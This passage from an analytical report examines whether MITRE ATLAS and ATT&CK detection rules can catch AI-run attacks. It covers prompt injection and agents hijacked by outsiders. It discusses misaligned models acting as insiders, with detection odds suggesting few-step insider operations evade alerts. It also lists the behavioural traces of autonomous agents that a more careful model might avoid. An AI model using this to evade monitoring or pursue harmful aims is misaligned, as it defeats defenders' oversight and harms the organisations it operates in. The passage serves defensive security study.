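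According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, and a February 2026 update added others that focus on agents. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, describes ATLAS as a classification of threats to machine learning systems, language model applications and agents. Agents appear in the catalogue mainly as targets of attacks.

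The same is true of an investigation into OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) matched incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones that attackers depend on. This kind of work should help companies protect their agents from outsiders. It may also help a little against misaligned models, since an agent that an outsider has taken over and an agent with its own harmful aim could do similar things inside a network. But an alert for the takeover itself wouldn't detect a misaligned model that nobody had taken over.

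MITRE updated ATT&CK twice in 2026. Hermes Codex, a security blog, reports that the April release added techniques and campaigns in which attackers use AI. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists prompt injection among the AI-related techniques added in October. In prompt injection the attacker is again a person, who hides instructions in material that a model will read.

Updates also create work for defenders. When MITRE split the tactic of evading defences in April, it merged the main technique for disabling security tools into a new one with a different number. Hermes Codex warned security teams to update any system that relied on the old number. If a team did not, its coverage chart might change even though its rules still detected the same behaviour.

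### Whether a new arrangement of old techniques escapes detection

Supporters of the orchestration view argue that a catalogue of separate actions leaves out what makes an AI-run operation dangerous. Anthropic's study of banned accounts partly supports this, because ATT&CK had no identifier for a model that runs the whole chain of actions itself. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues were discussing possible changes with MITRE, but it is not clear that the October additions fill this gap.

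Even if a catalogue has no entry for an operation, the operation's separate steps can still raise alerts. Guru and colleagues also found that some catalogued techniques were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts. These include logging in to other computers through remote access services and copying passwords stored by an operating system. Both were among the ten techniques with the most rules in the products that Virkud and colleagues studied. So existing rules cover some of the behaviour that is more common among the most dangerous attackers, although Anthropic saw this behaviour in how they used its model, and a victim would see it on the network.

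Longer operations also give defenders more chances to detect them. Suppose each technique has an independent 5% chance of raising an alert that somebody takes seriously. An operation that uses n techniques then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of raising at least one such alert.

| Operation | Techniques | Chance of at least one serious alert |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model that starts with the access it needs (invented) | 4 | 19% |
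| Median attack in Rahman's reports | 13 | 49% |
| The 2025 espionage campaign | 30 | 79% |

The 5% is also invented, and the chances of catching each step would not be independent, since a company with poor records would probably miss several steps for the same reason. Still, the calculation suggests that a long chain of familiar steps is a bad way to stay hidden. An insider that needs only a few steps is harder to catch, and it doesn't need impressive orchestration.

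The orchestration view is stronger on what happens after an alert. Most rules look for one isolated behaviour, and Virkud and colleagues note that rule-based products often can't trace a chain of events from cause to effect. Four of the 53 techniques without rules needed that kind of tracing. Alerts about a coordinated operation may therefore look to analysts like unrelated minor events on different machines. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Attack Flow project is for recording how the steps in an incident connect, and the Center's *Blog Posts* describe the latest version as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows. This helps people understand an attack they have already found, but the next attack may not follow the same sequence.

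Elastic considers rules that detect sequences of behaviour useful, but easier to evade than rules that detect a single serious outcome, such as credential theft. If Elastic is right, a catalogue of typical sequences is unlikely to replace the rules defenders already have.

An ATT&CK entry for autonomous orchestration would also be hard to turn into a detection rule, because system records don't directly show whether a person or a model chose the next step. Defenders have to infer this from side effects. In the Hugging Face intrusion, these included repeating actions that had already succeeded, following skilful attacks with malformed commands, and running searches that mentioned the test the agents were taking. Elastic recommends using such signs only as context for other alerts. A more careful model might leave few of them.

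Even a reliable sign of autonomy would be of limited use inside a company that uses AI agents, because those agents link dozens of steps without human help every day as part of their assigned work.
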